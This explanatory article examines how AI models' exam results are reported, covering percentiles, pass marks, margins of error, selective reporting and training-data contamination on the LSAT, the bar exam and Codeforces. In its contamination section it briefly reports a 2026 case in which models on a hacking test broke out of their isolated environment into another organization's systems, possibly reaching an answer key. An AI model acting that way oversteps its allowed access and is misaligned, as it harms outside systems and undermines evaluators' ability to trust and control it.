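Percentiles can hide progress at the bottom of a scale too. On Codeforces, a website for programming contests, OpenAI reported ratings of 260 for GPT-3.5 and 392 for GPT-4. It listed both as "below 5th" percentile, so comparing only the percentiles would show no change.

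### Points and percentiles on the LSAT

LSAT percentiles have the same defect. GPT-4 scored 14 points higher than GPT-3.5, which raised its percentile rank by 48 points. Another 17 points would take it to the maximum score of 180 but raise its rank by only 12.

*LSAT Performance with Regional, Gender, Racial/Ethnic, Repeater, and Accommodation Breakdowns* (Kelly and Morgan, 2026) reports a mean score of 151.87 and a standard deviation of 10.63 for the testing year that included GPT-4's launch. GPT-3.5's score of 149 was about 0.3 standard deviations below the mean, and GPT-4's 163 was a little over 1 above it, a gain of 1.3 standard deviations. The distance from 163 to the maximum score of 180 is a further 1.6 standard deviations. This is larger than the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, although in percentiles it is only a quarter as large.

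Standard deviations also allow a rough comparison between the two exams. Correcting the percentiles narrows the difference that startled Martinez, because GPT-4's gain on the bar exam falls from 80 percentile points to 60, while its gain on the other exam stays at 48. In standard deviations, however, GPT-4 gained almost twice as much on the bar exam, 2.5 against 1.3. The bar exam result is therefore still unusual after the correction, but both sets of percentiles make it hard to see how unusual.

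Even this comparison has a limit, because the size of a standard deviation depends on who takes the exam. If bar candidates, nearly all of them law graduates, are more alike in ability than LSAT candidates, a model needs a smaller real improvement to rise one standard deviation on the bar exam than on the LSAT.

The LSAT's comparison group has also changed over time. The previous edition of LSAC's *LSAT Percentiles*, which covers 2022 to 2025, puts a score of 163 at about the 82nd percentile. The latest edition, for 2023 to 2026, puts it at the 80th and GPT-3.5's 149 at the 33rd. A model that scored 163 today would therefore rank eight percentile points lower than OpenAI reported for GPT-4, which had the same score.

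An LSAT score of 163 now ranks below the 88th percentile that OpenAI reported for GPT-4, mainly because candidates have improved. By Kelly and Morgan's figures, the average score rose from 150.94 in 2018–19 to 152.66 in 2024–25. OpenAI may also have used an old table. A normal curve based on the 2018–19 figures puts 163 at about the 88th percentile, while one based on the 2022–23 figures puts it at about the 85th.

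Repeat candidates raise the average score on the LSAT but lower it on the bar exam. First-time LSAT takers score about 1.5 points lower than repeaters, according to Kelly and Morgan. This is probably because people retake the bar exam only if they failed, whereas anyone who hopes for a better law school may retake the LSAT. Comparing GPT-4 only with first-time takers therefore lowers its rank on the bar exam but would slightly raise its rank on the LSAT.

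LSAC's percentiles also count scores rather than people, so a person who took the test three times appears three times. In 2024–25, about 124,000 people took about 173,000 tests, though this matters little for the models discussed here.

### Pass marks and sudden leaps

A pass mark makes progress look even more sudden than a percentile does, because it reduces every score to pass or fail. Katz and colleagues tested several OpenAI models on the same multiple-choice questions. An early version of GPT-3 got 34.2% right, GPT-3.5 got 45.1%, ChatGPT 49.2% and GPT-4 75.7%. With a pass level of roughly 60%, only GPT-4 passes, and the 15-point gain from GPT-3 to ChatGPT does not show in the results.

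Splitting the exam into its seven subjects makes the change look even more dramatic. ChatGPT reached the 60% pass mark in one subject, real property, and GPT-4 reached it in all seven. But GPT-4 got 61.1% in civil procedure, so if it had missed a few more of those questions, the count would have been six, with almost no difference in ability. Still, the pass mark did not create the jump, because GPT-4's gain of 26.5 points over ChatGPT was much larger than the whole gain from GPT-3 to ChatGPT.

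Researchers have argued about a more general version of this problem. They used the term "emergent abilities" for tasks that larger language models could suddenly do and smaller ones could not do at all. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these leaps came from how researchers had scored the tasks.

Their argument is easiest to see with a ten-part answer, such as a ten-digit number, that earns credit only if every part is right. If a model gets each part right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole answer right about 11% of the time (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107). At 90% per part, it succeeds about 35% of the time, and at 99%, about 90%. Raising the accuracy on each part from 80% to 99%, an increase of less than a quarter, therefore raises the score more than eightfold.

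Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic problems with models from the GPT-3 family. Performance seemed to leap when they required the exact answer, but the same outputs showed steady improvement when they measured how close each answer was to the right one. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, they found that more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, an exact match with the right answer or a multiple-choice grade. They also produced artificial leaps in image-processing models by choosing a strict enough rule.

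Katz and colleagues had the models rank their top three answers to bar exam questions, which allows something like partial credit. On contract law, ChatGPT put the right answer first 48.5% of the time and GPT-4 did so 88.1%, a gap of about 40 points. The gap falls to 31 points when the top two choices count (65.5% for ChatGPT and 96.7% for GPT-4), and to 11 when the top three do. Some of that narrowing is automatic, since a random ranking would include the right answer in the top three 75% of the time. But ChatGPT could often rule out a wrong answer on questions it got wrong, and it earned no credit for that on the exam.

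One of the two main replies to Schaeffer and colleagues came from Jason Wei, who had led an influential paper on emergent abilities. He answered that for many tasks the strict score is the one people care about, because a sum that is nearly right is still wrong. This is a good defence of pass marks as a measure of usefulness, but it isn't evidence that the underlying skill jumped. A client needs a lawyer who has passed, and a model may become useful quite suddenly even if its skill has grown steadily.

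In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rather than by size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, and then began to improve. The pattern remained when the researchers used smoother scoring rules, so the choice of scoring rule probably doesn't explain every apparent leap, though it explains many.

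Schaeffer and colleagues returned to the subject in 2024 and explained why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast. Whether a model picks the right answer depends on the probability it gives to each wrong answer as well as to the right one. A model can give the right answer a higher probability than before and still choose a wrong one, if the probability of the wrong one has grown faster.

### What OpenAI could predict

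The debate matters for GPT-4 because OpenAI had predicted part of its performance in advance. Loss is useful for this because it changes gradually and registers small improvements that an exam would miss. OpenAI trained a series of smaller models, the largest with no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and fitted this formula to their losses:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the computation used in training, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of computation removes. The company calculated a and b from the small models and extended the curve to GPT-4. It made the prediction shortly after training began, without using partial results, and tested it on internal company code that was not in the training data. The final loss was very close to the prediction.

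By this measure, GPT-4 continued a smooth trend, but its exam results were not necessarily predictable. OpenAI's technical report contains no advance forecast for the bar exam, and Du and colleagues found that a particular skill can improve abruptly while loss falls steadily.

OpenAI also forecast one practical result, GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of problems that involve writing short Python programs. It used models trained with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's computation to predict the average logarithm of the pass rate. On a logarithmic scale, going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 40% to 80%, so the measure shows progress even while a model still fails nearly every time. This is close to what Schaeffer and colleagues recommend.

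The predictions were good but incomplete. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It reports very accurate predictions for one group and almost equally good ones for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. On a separate task called Hindsight Neglect, scores had fallen as models got larger across several smaller models. Extending that trend would have predicted a further fall, but GPT-4 reversed it.

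Outsiders can't use the loss curve to work out how much of the 85-point gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 OpenAI should have expected from a larger training run. OpenAI kept the amount of computation secret and drew its graph with GPT-4's computation set to 1, so outsiders don't know where GPT-3.5 belongs on it.

### Which scale to use

The right scale depends on what the reader wants to know:

| Question | Suitable scale |
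|---|---|
| Would the model have qualified for a licence? | The pass mark, with the score beside it |
| How does it rank among people? | A percentile, with the group and date |
| How much better is one model than another on this exam? | Scaled points, or the share of correct answers if both models had the same questions |
| Was the gain larger on one exam than on another? | Standard deviations, as a rough guide |
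| Did a new model break with an earlier trend? | Loss, or a score with partial credit |

None of these scales can measure progress for long once models approach the top score on an exam. To keep measuring it, researchers need scales that combine many benchmarks.

The bar examiners now give similar advice. Score reports for the new bar exam include an official figure called "Percent Below", the share of candidates in the same sitting who scored lower. Schwartz (2026), who directs testing statistics at NCBE, warns against using it to compare sittings or judge trends over time, because a candidate with similar scaled scores in February and July could see a large change in Percent Below due to different people taking the exam. A company that tests its next model on the new exam can quote an official percentile, but it will still have to say whether the percentile comes from February or July.

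## Allowing for chance and for the choice of exam

Someone who took a different edition of the LSAT a week later would probably get a slightly different score without having learned or forgotten anything. LawHub's *How Is the LSAT Scored?* lists guessing, illness and hunger as possible reasons. A language model's score can also vary, because some of its answers are little better than guesses and one edition may have more questions that are easy for it than another. OpenAI ran nearly all its final multiple-choice exams just once, so every score in its table includes some luck. Luck also matters when people choose which of many results to repeat.

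### The margin of error in an LSAT score

GPT-4 answered 76 of 100 LSAT questions correctly. Suppose those 100 were a random sample from a very large pool of similar questions. The standard error is the typical distance between a model's score on such a sample and the score it would get on the whole pool. For a share p of correct answers to n questions, the formula is:

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.76 × 0.24 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points

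A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value about 95% of the time. GPT-4's interval runs from 68% to 84%.

In LSAC's official conversion table for the February 2024 LSAT, which had 75 scored questions, 68% right gives a score of 158, 76% gives 162 and 84% gives 167. The January 2023 table gives the same three scores. (OpenAI used a different set of questions, on which 76% came to 163.) Chance alone therefore leaves a range of about nine points, from roughly the 72nd percentile to the 92nd among people who took the LSAT in 2022–23.

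LSAC's *LSAT Score Bands* explains that law schools receive each score with a band around it to show its uncertainty. LSAC calculates the band from the standard error of measurement, which estimates how far scores typically stray from a person's real proficiency and has tended to be about 2.6 points on the LSAT. Two standard errors either side of 163 give a range from 158 to 168, almost the same as the range from the simple formula, even though the 2.6 comes from testing people.

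The gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is less certain than either score, because both scores contain error. If each has a standard error of 2.6 points, the difference between them has a standard error of √(2.6² + 2.6²), or about 3.7. The 95% interval for the 14-point gain then runs from about 7 points to 21, so GPT-4 was almost certainly better at the LSAT, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Comparing the two models' answers question by question would probably narrow the interval, but OpenAI's report gives only totals.

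Smaller differences on the same exam mean very little. GPT-4 scored 163 with images and 161 without, a difference of less than one standard error. OpenAI's training on human feedback seemed to raise the share of right answers from 67% to 72%, but the standard error of that difference is about 6.5 percentage points, so the increase is weak evidence that the training helped with the LSAT.

The bar exam result is much less likely to be due to chance. On the exam's 200-question multiple-choice half, GPT-4 beat ChatGPT by 26.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points.

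### A perfect score

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models, most of them from 2025, on the April 2025 LSAT. The models' training data ended before that exam came out, so they could not have memorized it. The exam had 77 questions, 50 in logical reasoning and 27 in reading comprehension. Ku also used 1,037 questions from ten older tests, and gave the models one question at a time.

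Each model worked under three prompts. The minimal one simply asked for the answer. The structured one told the model to act as an LSAT instructor with a perfect score and to work through the premises, the conclusion and each wrong answer. The last told it to reply with a single letter. These are the results, with the number right out of 77 for each prompt:

| Model | Minimal | Structured | Letter only | Older tests, minimal prompt |
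|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 | 76 | 76 | 98.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74 | 74 | 76 | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76 | 74 | 74 | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76 | 77 | 77 | 97.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 77 | 76 | 74 | 97.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 71 | 72 | 72 | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 41 | 46 | 54 | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 43 | 39 | 39 | 56.7% |

The last two are small models that DeepSeek trained to imitate the written reasoning of its much larger R1.

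Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking got all 77 questions right with the minimal prompt, and DeepSeek-R1 did so with the other two prompts. But on the older tests, these two models had the lowest scores of the five strongest models, while GPT-5, which never got all 77 right, had the highest. This strongly suggests that luck had a lot to do with which model got a perfect score.

The arithmetic points the same way. If Kimi K2 Thinking gets 97.2% of such questions right, and its mistakes are independent of one another, its chance of a perfect exam is:

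0.972^77 ≈ 0.11

So it would manage one about 11% of the time. GPT-5's chance, at 98.8% per question, is about 39%. If the five strongest models each take the exam once, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets everything right is about three in four. (The true figure is probably lower, because a hard question can catch several models at once.)

Ku gave those five models the exam under three prompts, for fifteen attempts in total. If each attempt's chance of a perfect score is estimated from the model's accuracy on the older tests with the same prompt, the expected number of perfect exams is 3.2, and the actual number was three. This estimate assumes that the April 2025 exam was about as hard as the older ones, but the match is close enough that the perfect scores need no special explanation. None of Ku's other results on the exam, with shuffled answers or repeated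 samples, was perfect.

A candidate who misses one of the LSAT's 77 questions still gets 180, the maximum score, as Ku notes about GPT-5. A model that gets 97.2% of questions right on average would get at least 76 right, and so score 180, about 36% of the time.

Whichever model got the perfect score, the five strongest all scored between 96% and 100% on this exam under every prompt. Three wrong answers would have given a score of 177 on both LSAC tables above. GPT-4 scored 76% on an older exam, and luck can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Ku reports only one result below 96% for any of the five when they could reason before answering. In the repeated-sampling test, 72 of Claude Opus 4's first answers (93.5%) were correct.

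### Prompts, shuffled answers and repeated samples

Changing the prompt made almost no difference to the strong models. On the 1,037 older questions, none of the five models' scores changed by more than 0.8 percentage points between prompts, whereas Martinez had changed GPT-4's bar exam score by almost nine points by changing the prompt. Models that are right 98% of the time have little room to improve, but a worse prompt could still have lowered their scores.

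One small model's apparent gain of 17 percentage points from a change of prompt was almost certainly due to chance. DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B got 41 answers right with the minimal prompt and 54 when it had to reply with a single letter, a statistically significant difference. On the larger set, its scores with the same two prompts were 63.2% and 62.7%. Across eight models, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will produce at least one false alarm about a third of the time. Without the larger set, Ku might have reported the gain as a real effect.

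Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, especially with only 77 questions. Ku therefore also tested whether the differences on the larger set were reliably smaller than two percentage points. The differences passed this test in all nine comparisons for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, in five for Kimi K2 Thinking, and in none for the small models.

Shuffling the order of the answer choices changed the strong models' scores on the larger set by at most 0.3 points, so they weren't relying on the position of the right answer. The small models' scores were just as steady, but because their gains and losses nearly cancelled out. After the shuffle, DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B missed 150 questions it had got right before and correctly answered 158 it had missed. Its result changed on almost 30% of the questions, which suggests that many of its right answers were lucky.

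Ku also had each model answer every question five times and took the most common answer. This raised the strong models' scores on the larger set by between 0.7 and 1.7 percentage points. Ku calls these gains negligible and the models' errors "deterministic", meaning that a model makes the same mistake each time. GPT-5 doesn't fit that description well. On its first attempt it got only about 28 of the 1,037 questions wrong, and taking the most common answer corrected 18 of those mistakes. So most of them came from randomness in its answers, and a second attempt might well have avoided them. For the other four strong models, taking the most common answer corrected between about a third and just over half of the mistakes.

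### Switching the reasoning off

Testers could switch off the reasoning that comes before an answer only in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Without it, Claude Opus 4 fell from 76 right answers to 70 on the April 2025 exam, and GPT-5 fell from 76 to 72. Ku's abstract gives the drop as up to 8 percentage points.

That figure is accurate, but it amounts to only six questions and is the larger of the two results from the smaller test. On the 1,037 older questions, the drop was 2.5 points for Claude Opus 4 and 3.4 for GPT-5, which are much better estimates. The effect there is also far too consistent to be chance. GPT-5 got 38 questions right only with reasoning and 3 right only without it, making about 12 mistakes with reasoning and about 47 without. For Claude Opus 4, nearly all the benefit was in logical reasoning, with almost none in reading comprehension.

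Ku concludes that a perfect LSAT score comes from a model's reasoning, and reasoning does account for much of the last few points. But with reasoning switched off, both models still got more than 90% on the April 2025 exam and more than 95% on the older ones, so something else must explain most of the improvement over GPT-4's 76%. Reasoning could still have contributed indirectly to that improvement, because these models had been trained to reason and may have kept some of the benefit.

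In a final pilot experiment, Ku tried to improve the weakest model by training a copy of DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B to grade written reasoning, using official explanations of 209 LSAT questions. The grader then chose the best of five answers to each question. The score on the April 2025 exam rose from 40 right answers to 49, while a majority vote scored 43. Compared with the vote, the grader gained nine questions and lost three. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time, so this result needs a larger test.

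### The exams outside the headline

OpenAI's 2023 table has 34 rows. GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 in 26 of them, the same in seven and lower in one. For 26 rows, percentiles allow at least a rough comparison between the models. These include the largest gains and several of the smallest. Where OpenAI gave a range of percentiles, the table has the lower end, as OpenAI's own chart does:

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Change in percentile points |
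|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 10th | 90th | +80 |
| USA Biology Olympiad semifinal | 31st | 99th | +68 |
| GRE Quantitative | 25th | 80th | +55 |
| AP Macroeconomics | 33rd | 84th | +51 |
| AP Chemistry | 22nd | 71st | +49 |
| LSAT | 40th | 88th | +48 |
| SAT Reading and Writing | 87th | 93rd | +6 |
| GRE Writing | 54th | 54th | 0 |
| AP English Language | 14th | 14th | 0 |
| AP English Literature | 8th | 8th | 0 |
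| AMC 10 | 10th | 6th | −4 |

American high school students take Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which have a top score of 5, to earn university credit. The AMC 10 is a school mathematics competition.

The bar exam had the largest reported gain. Across the table's 26 rows, the average gain was about 25 percentile points and the median about 20. These figures count Codeforces as no change because both models stayed below the 5th percentile. Without other information, the best guess for the gain on another exam in the table is about 20 points, a quarter of the bar exam's gain.

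That summary still slightly favors GPT-4, because GPT-4 could see images and GPT-3.5 couldn't. With the text-only version of GPT-4, the median gain falls to 13 points and 11 of the 26 rows show no gain. The gain on the bar exam stays at 80 points.

GPT-4 showed no gain on the AP exams in art history, environmental science and psychology because GPT-3.5 already had the top score of 5. But both models also scored the same on the two AP English exams, with 2 out of 5 on each, and on GRE Writing, with 4 out of 6. These coarse scales could hide a small improvement, but they left room for a large one. A reader who saw only these three results would have concluded that GPT-4 wrote no better than GPT-3.5.

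GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, down from GPT-3.5's 36. A right answer is worth six points, so the difference was one question out of 25, and a headline about the decline would have been just as misleading. On the AMC 12, a similar competition for older students, GPT-4 doubled GPT-3.5's score from 30 to 60. Chance could also fairly easily produce that difference of five right answers.

GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 in all eight rows without percentiles. The share of right answers rose from 53% to 75% on a set of medical self-assessment questions, and from 46% to 77% on the theory part of an advanced exam for wine waiters. On LeetCode, a site for programming practice, GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems, up from 12 for GPT-3.5, but only 3 of 45 hard ones, up from none. Across all 34 rows, the improvement was broad but usually much smaller than on the bar exam.

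Choosing the largest of many results exaggerates it, even if every result was measured honestly. Suppose the true gain were 25 points on all 26 exams, and luck typically moved each result up or down by 10. The largest result would still show a gain of about 45 points on average. Luck can't explain all of the bar exam's 80-point gain, because GPT-4's lead in multiple choice was far outside the margin of error. But the exam with the largest gain is more likely than the others to have benefited from luck, generous grading or a favourable comparison group. Using February candidates for comparison did add to the bar exam's figure. With Martinez's correction to 60 points, the bar exam would drop to second place, behind the biology olympiad.

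OpenAI reported the weaker results in the same table as the stronger ones, but chose the bar exam for the abstract and the launch announcement. It describes its tests only as a "diverse set of benchmarks", without saying why it chose these exams or whether it tried any others.

An average over the table has a similar weakness. Fifteen of the 26 rows are AP exams, so the average mostly reflects the models' results in high school subjects. Including more writing exams would have made the average gain smaller, and more professional exams might have made it larger. The average also has the defects of percentiles, so it is useful mainly as a check on the headline.

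### Error bars for AI test results

Anyone who publishes a model's exam score should also give the number of questions and a 95% interval. The formula used for GPT-4's LSAT score is good enough when a model gets between about 10% and 90% of 100 or more questions right. It fails for scores near 100%, and would give Kimi K2 Thinking's 77 out of 77 a margin of error of zero. The rule of three is a simple substitute. If a model makes no mistakes in n questions, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. For 77 questions that is 3.9%, so a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 96%.

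The formula also treats every question as independent, but LSAT reading questions come in groups of about seven on the same passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get several wrong. The usual correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1) × r), where m is the number of questions in a group and r is the correlation between results within it. With groups of seven and a modest correlation of 0.1, the standard error is about 26% larger than the simple formula gives.

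When two models have taken the same exam, testers should compare them question by question, because the questions that both get right or both get wrong don't show which is better. In Ku's shuffling test, reordering the answers changed GPT-5's result on only 5 of the 1,037 questions. Comparing the two runs question by question gives their difference a standard error of 0.22 percentage points, less than half the 0.48 from treating the runs as unrelated.

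Running the same exam many times is also worthwhile, but it averages out only the randomness in the model's answers. Martinez's 50 runs give a very precise estimate of GPT-4's average on one practice bar exam. They don't measure how it would do on a different set of 200 questions, so the margin of error for the bar exam in general hardly shrinks.

The best protection against selective reporting is to name the main exam, prompt and scoring rule before testing, and to publish every run. If a report doesn't do this, readers can at least count the models, prompts and exams it mentions and ask how good the best of that many results would have been by luck alone.

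Testers can also work out in advance how many questions they need. If they compared only total scores, they would need about 3,800 questions, or about fifty LSATs' worth, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that is right 97% of the time and one that is right 98% of the time.

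## Checking whether the model had seen the questions

GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 on the bar exam was too large to be luck, but GPT-4 could still have got some answers right from memory. The text that language models learn from includes old exam papers and online discussions of them. If a question and its answer were in a model's training data, a correct answer is poor evidence that the model could answer a new question. Researchers call it contamination when training data contains test questions or close copies of them. Many also use the word when a model finds answers during the test itself.

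### How answers reach a model

| Form of contamination | How it raises a score | When it distorts a comparison between two models |
|---|---|---|
| Exact questions | The model recalls the answer | Only one model has read them, or one remembers them better |
| Reworded copies | The model recognizes the problem under new names or numbers | The same, and a search for exact text won't find the copies |
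| Discussion of the answers | The model has read why an option is right | The discussion went online after the older model's training ended |
| Training on similar exams | The model learns the exam's patterns, which also helps with new questions | The newer model had more practice |
| Answers found during the test | The model looks them up on the web or in its files | Only the newer model can search |

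*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) divides the subject a little differently, grouping exact and reworded copies together because keeping the exam secret would have prevented both. It stresses that secrecy prevents nothing else. In fields such as law, people write questions from published material, so a model may have read the source of a question that was never leaked. On a bar exam this is partly harmless, since candidates are supposed to know published law, but it is not harmless if the model has read an explanation of the exact question on the paper.

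Practice on similar exams is harder to judge. Human candidates also work through past papers, so it isn't unfair in itself for a model to do the same, though it may have read far more of them. But a company that gives its new model more bar exam practice can raise the model's score on that exam without making it much better at anything else.

If two models were trained on the same questions and memorized them equally well, both scores rise and much of the gap between them remains. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come fairly close to this. According to *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023), both have a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, meaning that their training data contains little or nothing from after that date. But they may not have memorized the questions equally well. Larger models memorize more of their training data, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets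 Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), and OpenAI has kept GPT-4's size secret.

Comparing GPT-4 with a model of 2026 is much riskier. Anthropic's current models have a cutoff of June 2026, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code. Their training data may include any exam published in the nearly five years since GPT-4's cutoff. It may even include GPT-4's bar exam essays, because Katz and colleagues put them all online. When newer models have seen more of a test than older ones, scores rise faster than ability. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes this problem for AI benchmarks in general.

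Many models can now search the web and run programs, so they can look up answers during a test, unlike GPT-4 in 2023, which had no internet access. A search can turn up the answer key even for an exam newer than the model, so Angulo and colleagues argue that testers must check for this in every run. They cite a case from July 2026 in which models taking a hacking test broke out of their isolated environment and into another organization's systems. Accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key that way.

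### OpenAI's search for copied questions

OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data for copies of the exam questions. It first deleted everything except letters and numbers from both the questions and the training data. It then took three random 50-character strings from each question, or the whole question if it was shorter than that. OpenAI flagged a question if any of its strings appeared in the training data, and calculated a second score from the unflagged questions.

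Fifty characters is about ten English words, so this method finds only copies that keep long stretches of the original wording. If a website published an exam question with one word in five changed at random, a given stretch of ten words would survive intact about 11% of the time (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11). All three strings would fail to match about 70% of the time (0.89^3 ≈ 0.70), and the question would be counted as new.

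The search also ignored the answers, so it flagged a question whether the matching page gave the answer or only quoted the question. OpenAI acknowledges that this could produce false alarms. The company did not search the much smaller set of data it used to train the model on human feedback. It published separate scores for flagged and unflagged questions only for GPT-4, so nobody outside the company can work out how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 on the unflagged questions alone.

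*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a search like this misses. The researchers searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for texts that pose the same task as a test question in different words, or a broader task that includes it. OpenAI's method caught 6.52% of these texts for problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and 0.27% for a set of short Python exercises. All the methods they tried, combined, caught only 10.87% and 0.57%. Programming problems may be easier to restate than LSAT questions, so the search may do better on law exams, but "0% flagged" is weak evidence that a model has seen nothing similar.

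### The LSAT result

Only five of the 34 exams in OpenAI's table had a larger share of flagged questions than the LSAT:

| LSAT questions | Number | GPT-4's right answers | Share right | LSAT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 39 | 25 | 64% | |
| Not flagged | 61 | 51 | 84% | 169 |
| All | 100 | 76 | 76% | 163 |

GPT-4 scored about 20 percentage points lower on the flagged questions than on the others, whereas it should have scored higher if it had been reciting answers. On other exams, it sometimes scored higher on the flagged questions and sometimes lower, and OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect on the results.

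The LSAT figures can't support that conclusion by themselves, because the flagged questions may simply have been harder. Suppose GPT-4 would have got only 19 of the 39 flagged questions right without having seen them, and contamination raised that to 25. The six extra right answers would be worth roughly three points on the LSAT scale, but GPT-4 would still have done much worse on the flagged questions than on the others.

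Such a difference in difficulty could plausibly come from the way LSAT questions are grouped. Many share a reading passage or, at the time, a logic game. If OpenAI's search covered the shared text, a single match could have flagged the whole group. Many of the 39 questions could then have come from a few logic games, and GPT-4 may have been bad at logic games whether or not it had seen them.

Differences in difficulty can also make a model seem to have remembered questions when it hasn't. Spiesberger and colleagues found more duplicates of easy Codeforces problems than of hard ones, so a model might do better on the duplicated problems even if it remembered none of them. To separate memory from difficulty, OpenAI would have needed to know how often human candidates got each LSAT question right.

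Chance may also have contributed. With groups this small, a gap of 20 points is about 2.2 standard errors. Luck would produce a gap that large about one time in forty, and OpenAI's table has more than thirty such comparisons. The largest comparison, which covers 1,080 medical self-assessment questions, is more informative. OpenAI flagged 200 of them, and GPT-4 got 73.0% of the flagged questions right and 75.1% of the rest. A large advantage from having seen the questions should have shown up in a sample of that size, unless the flagged questions were also much harder.

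OpenAI reported the lower of the two scores, which is cautious because it removes any credit that would disappear with the flagged questions. On the mathematics part of the SAT, for example, GPT-4 scored 710 on all the questions and 700 on the unflagged ones, so OpenAI reported 700. On the LSAT, the full exam gave the lower score, so OpenAI reported 163. That score includes all 39 flagged questions, so it is not a score with contamination removed.

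### The Codeforces evidence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor thought that OpenAI might have tested GPT-4 on its own training data. In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, they called the search for 50-character strings "brittle", because changing the names and numbers in a question would be enough to defeat it. (They also objected that exams don't test professional work, which is a separate issue.)

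Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence came from Horace He, who had tested GPT-4 on easy Codeforces problems. It solved all 10 problems from before 2021 and none of 10 recent ones. If the two sets were equally hard, a split this extreme would occur by chance about once in 90,000 times. Narayanan and Kapoor then tested problems from different parts of 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy ones from before 5 September but none from after 12 September, which matches its training cutoff almost exactly. When given only a problem's title, it produced a link to the contest the problem came from, which it could only have done from memory.

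OpenAI used recent contests to calculate GPT-4's Codeforces rating, so the rating was not inflated in this way, and GPT-4 did very badly. But most of the other exams came from public sources, and a model that can solve only old Codeforces problems might also do well on old exam papers and worse on new ones.

The bar exam is the least vulnerable to this objection. OpenAI's search flagged none of its questions, and Narayanan and Kapoor accepted in a footnote that the exam was probably a new one. The search result is the weaker evidence because such searches miss a lot. It is also unclear how much text OpenAI searched, since its table gives the exam's maximum score, 400, as the number of questions.

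The written half of the bar exam has the best protection against contamination, although its grading is the least reliable. Its essays and practical tasks came from July 2022, ten months after GPT-4's training cutoff. GPT-4 also learned from a small amount of later data, which is unlikely to have included these questions. The multiple-choice questions were not new, but they came from a practice exam that NCBE sells, so free copies were probably rarer than those of a public exam.

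Roberts and colleagues followed up on the Codeforces claim using 6,738 problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. They counted how often each problem appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If a model relies on memory, it should do better on problems that appear there often, but only on those from before the cutoff. GPT-4 followed this pattern. For each step up a logarithmic scale of GitHub mentions, its odds of passing a test rose by 4.5% on older problems and did not rise on newer ones. The figures for GPT-3.5 were 2.5% and 1.4%, a much less clear contrast.

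Both models had probably seen some of the older problems, and GPT-4 seems to have benefited more, so contamination may have widened the gap between their scores on those problems. But GPT-4 was also more likely than GPT-3.5 to solve problems from after the cutoff, at every level of difficulty, so part of its advantage in programming was real improvement.

### Exams newer than the training data

A model can't have memorized an exam that didn't exist when its training ended. Ku therefore chose an LSAT from after the models' cutoffs. Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025), a group in South Korea, went further in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, testing 24 models on the mathematics section of the country's college entrance exam, held on 13 November 2025. The exam's writers spend about 40 days beforehand in a closed facility without electronic devices or outside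 contact. The researchers typed up all 46 questions and began testing within two hours of their release, using only models that had come out before the exam.

When the questions were given as Korean text, GPT-5 Codex scored 100 out of 100, Grok 4 scored 97.8, and GPT-5 and the much smaller gpt-oss-20B both scored 95.7. A score of 95.7 is 44 right answers out of 46, so only two questions separated these four models. Llama 4 Maverick came last with 21.7.

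None of these scores can come from memorized questions. But we can't use them to estimate how much contamination inflates other scores, because the researchers didn't test the models on older exams for comparison. The models may also have benefited from practice on earlier exams. Since 2022, each numbered question has kept the same format and number of marks, so a model could have learned what to expect, as Korean students do.

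Other researchers have compared scores on old and new questions. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics contests soon after they take place. Many models scored 10 to 20% higher on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American school competition, than on the 2025 edition, and the researchers concluded that the 2024 problems had leaked into training data. Even the 2025 edition was not entirely new, because similar versions of eight of its problems were already online.

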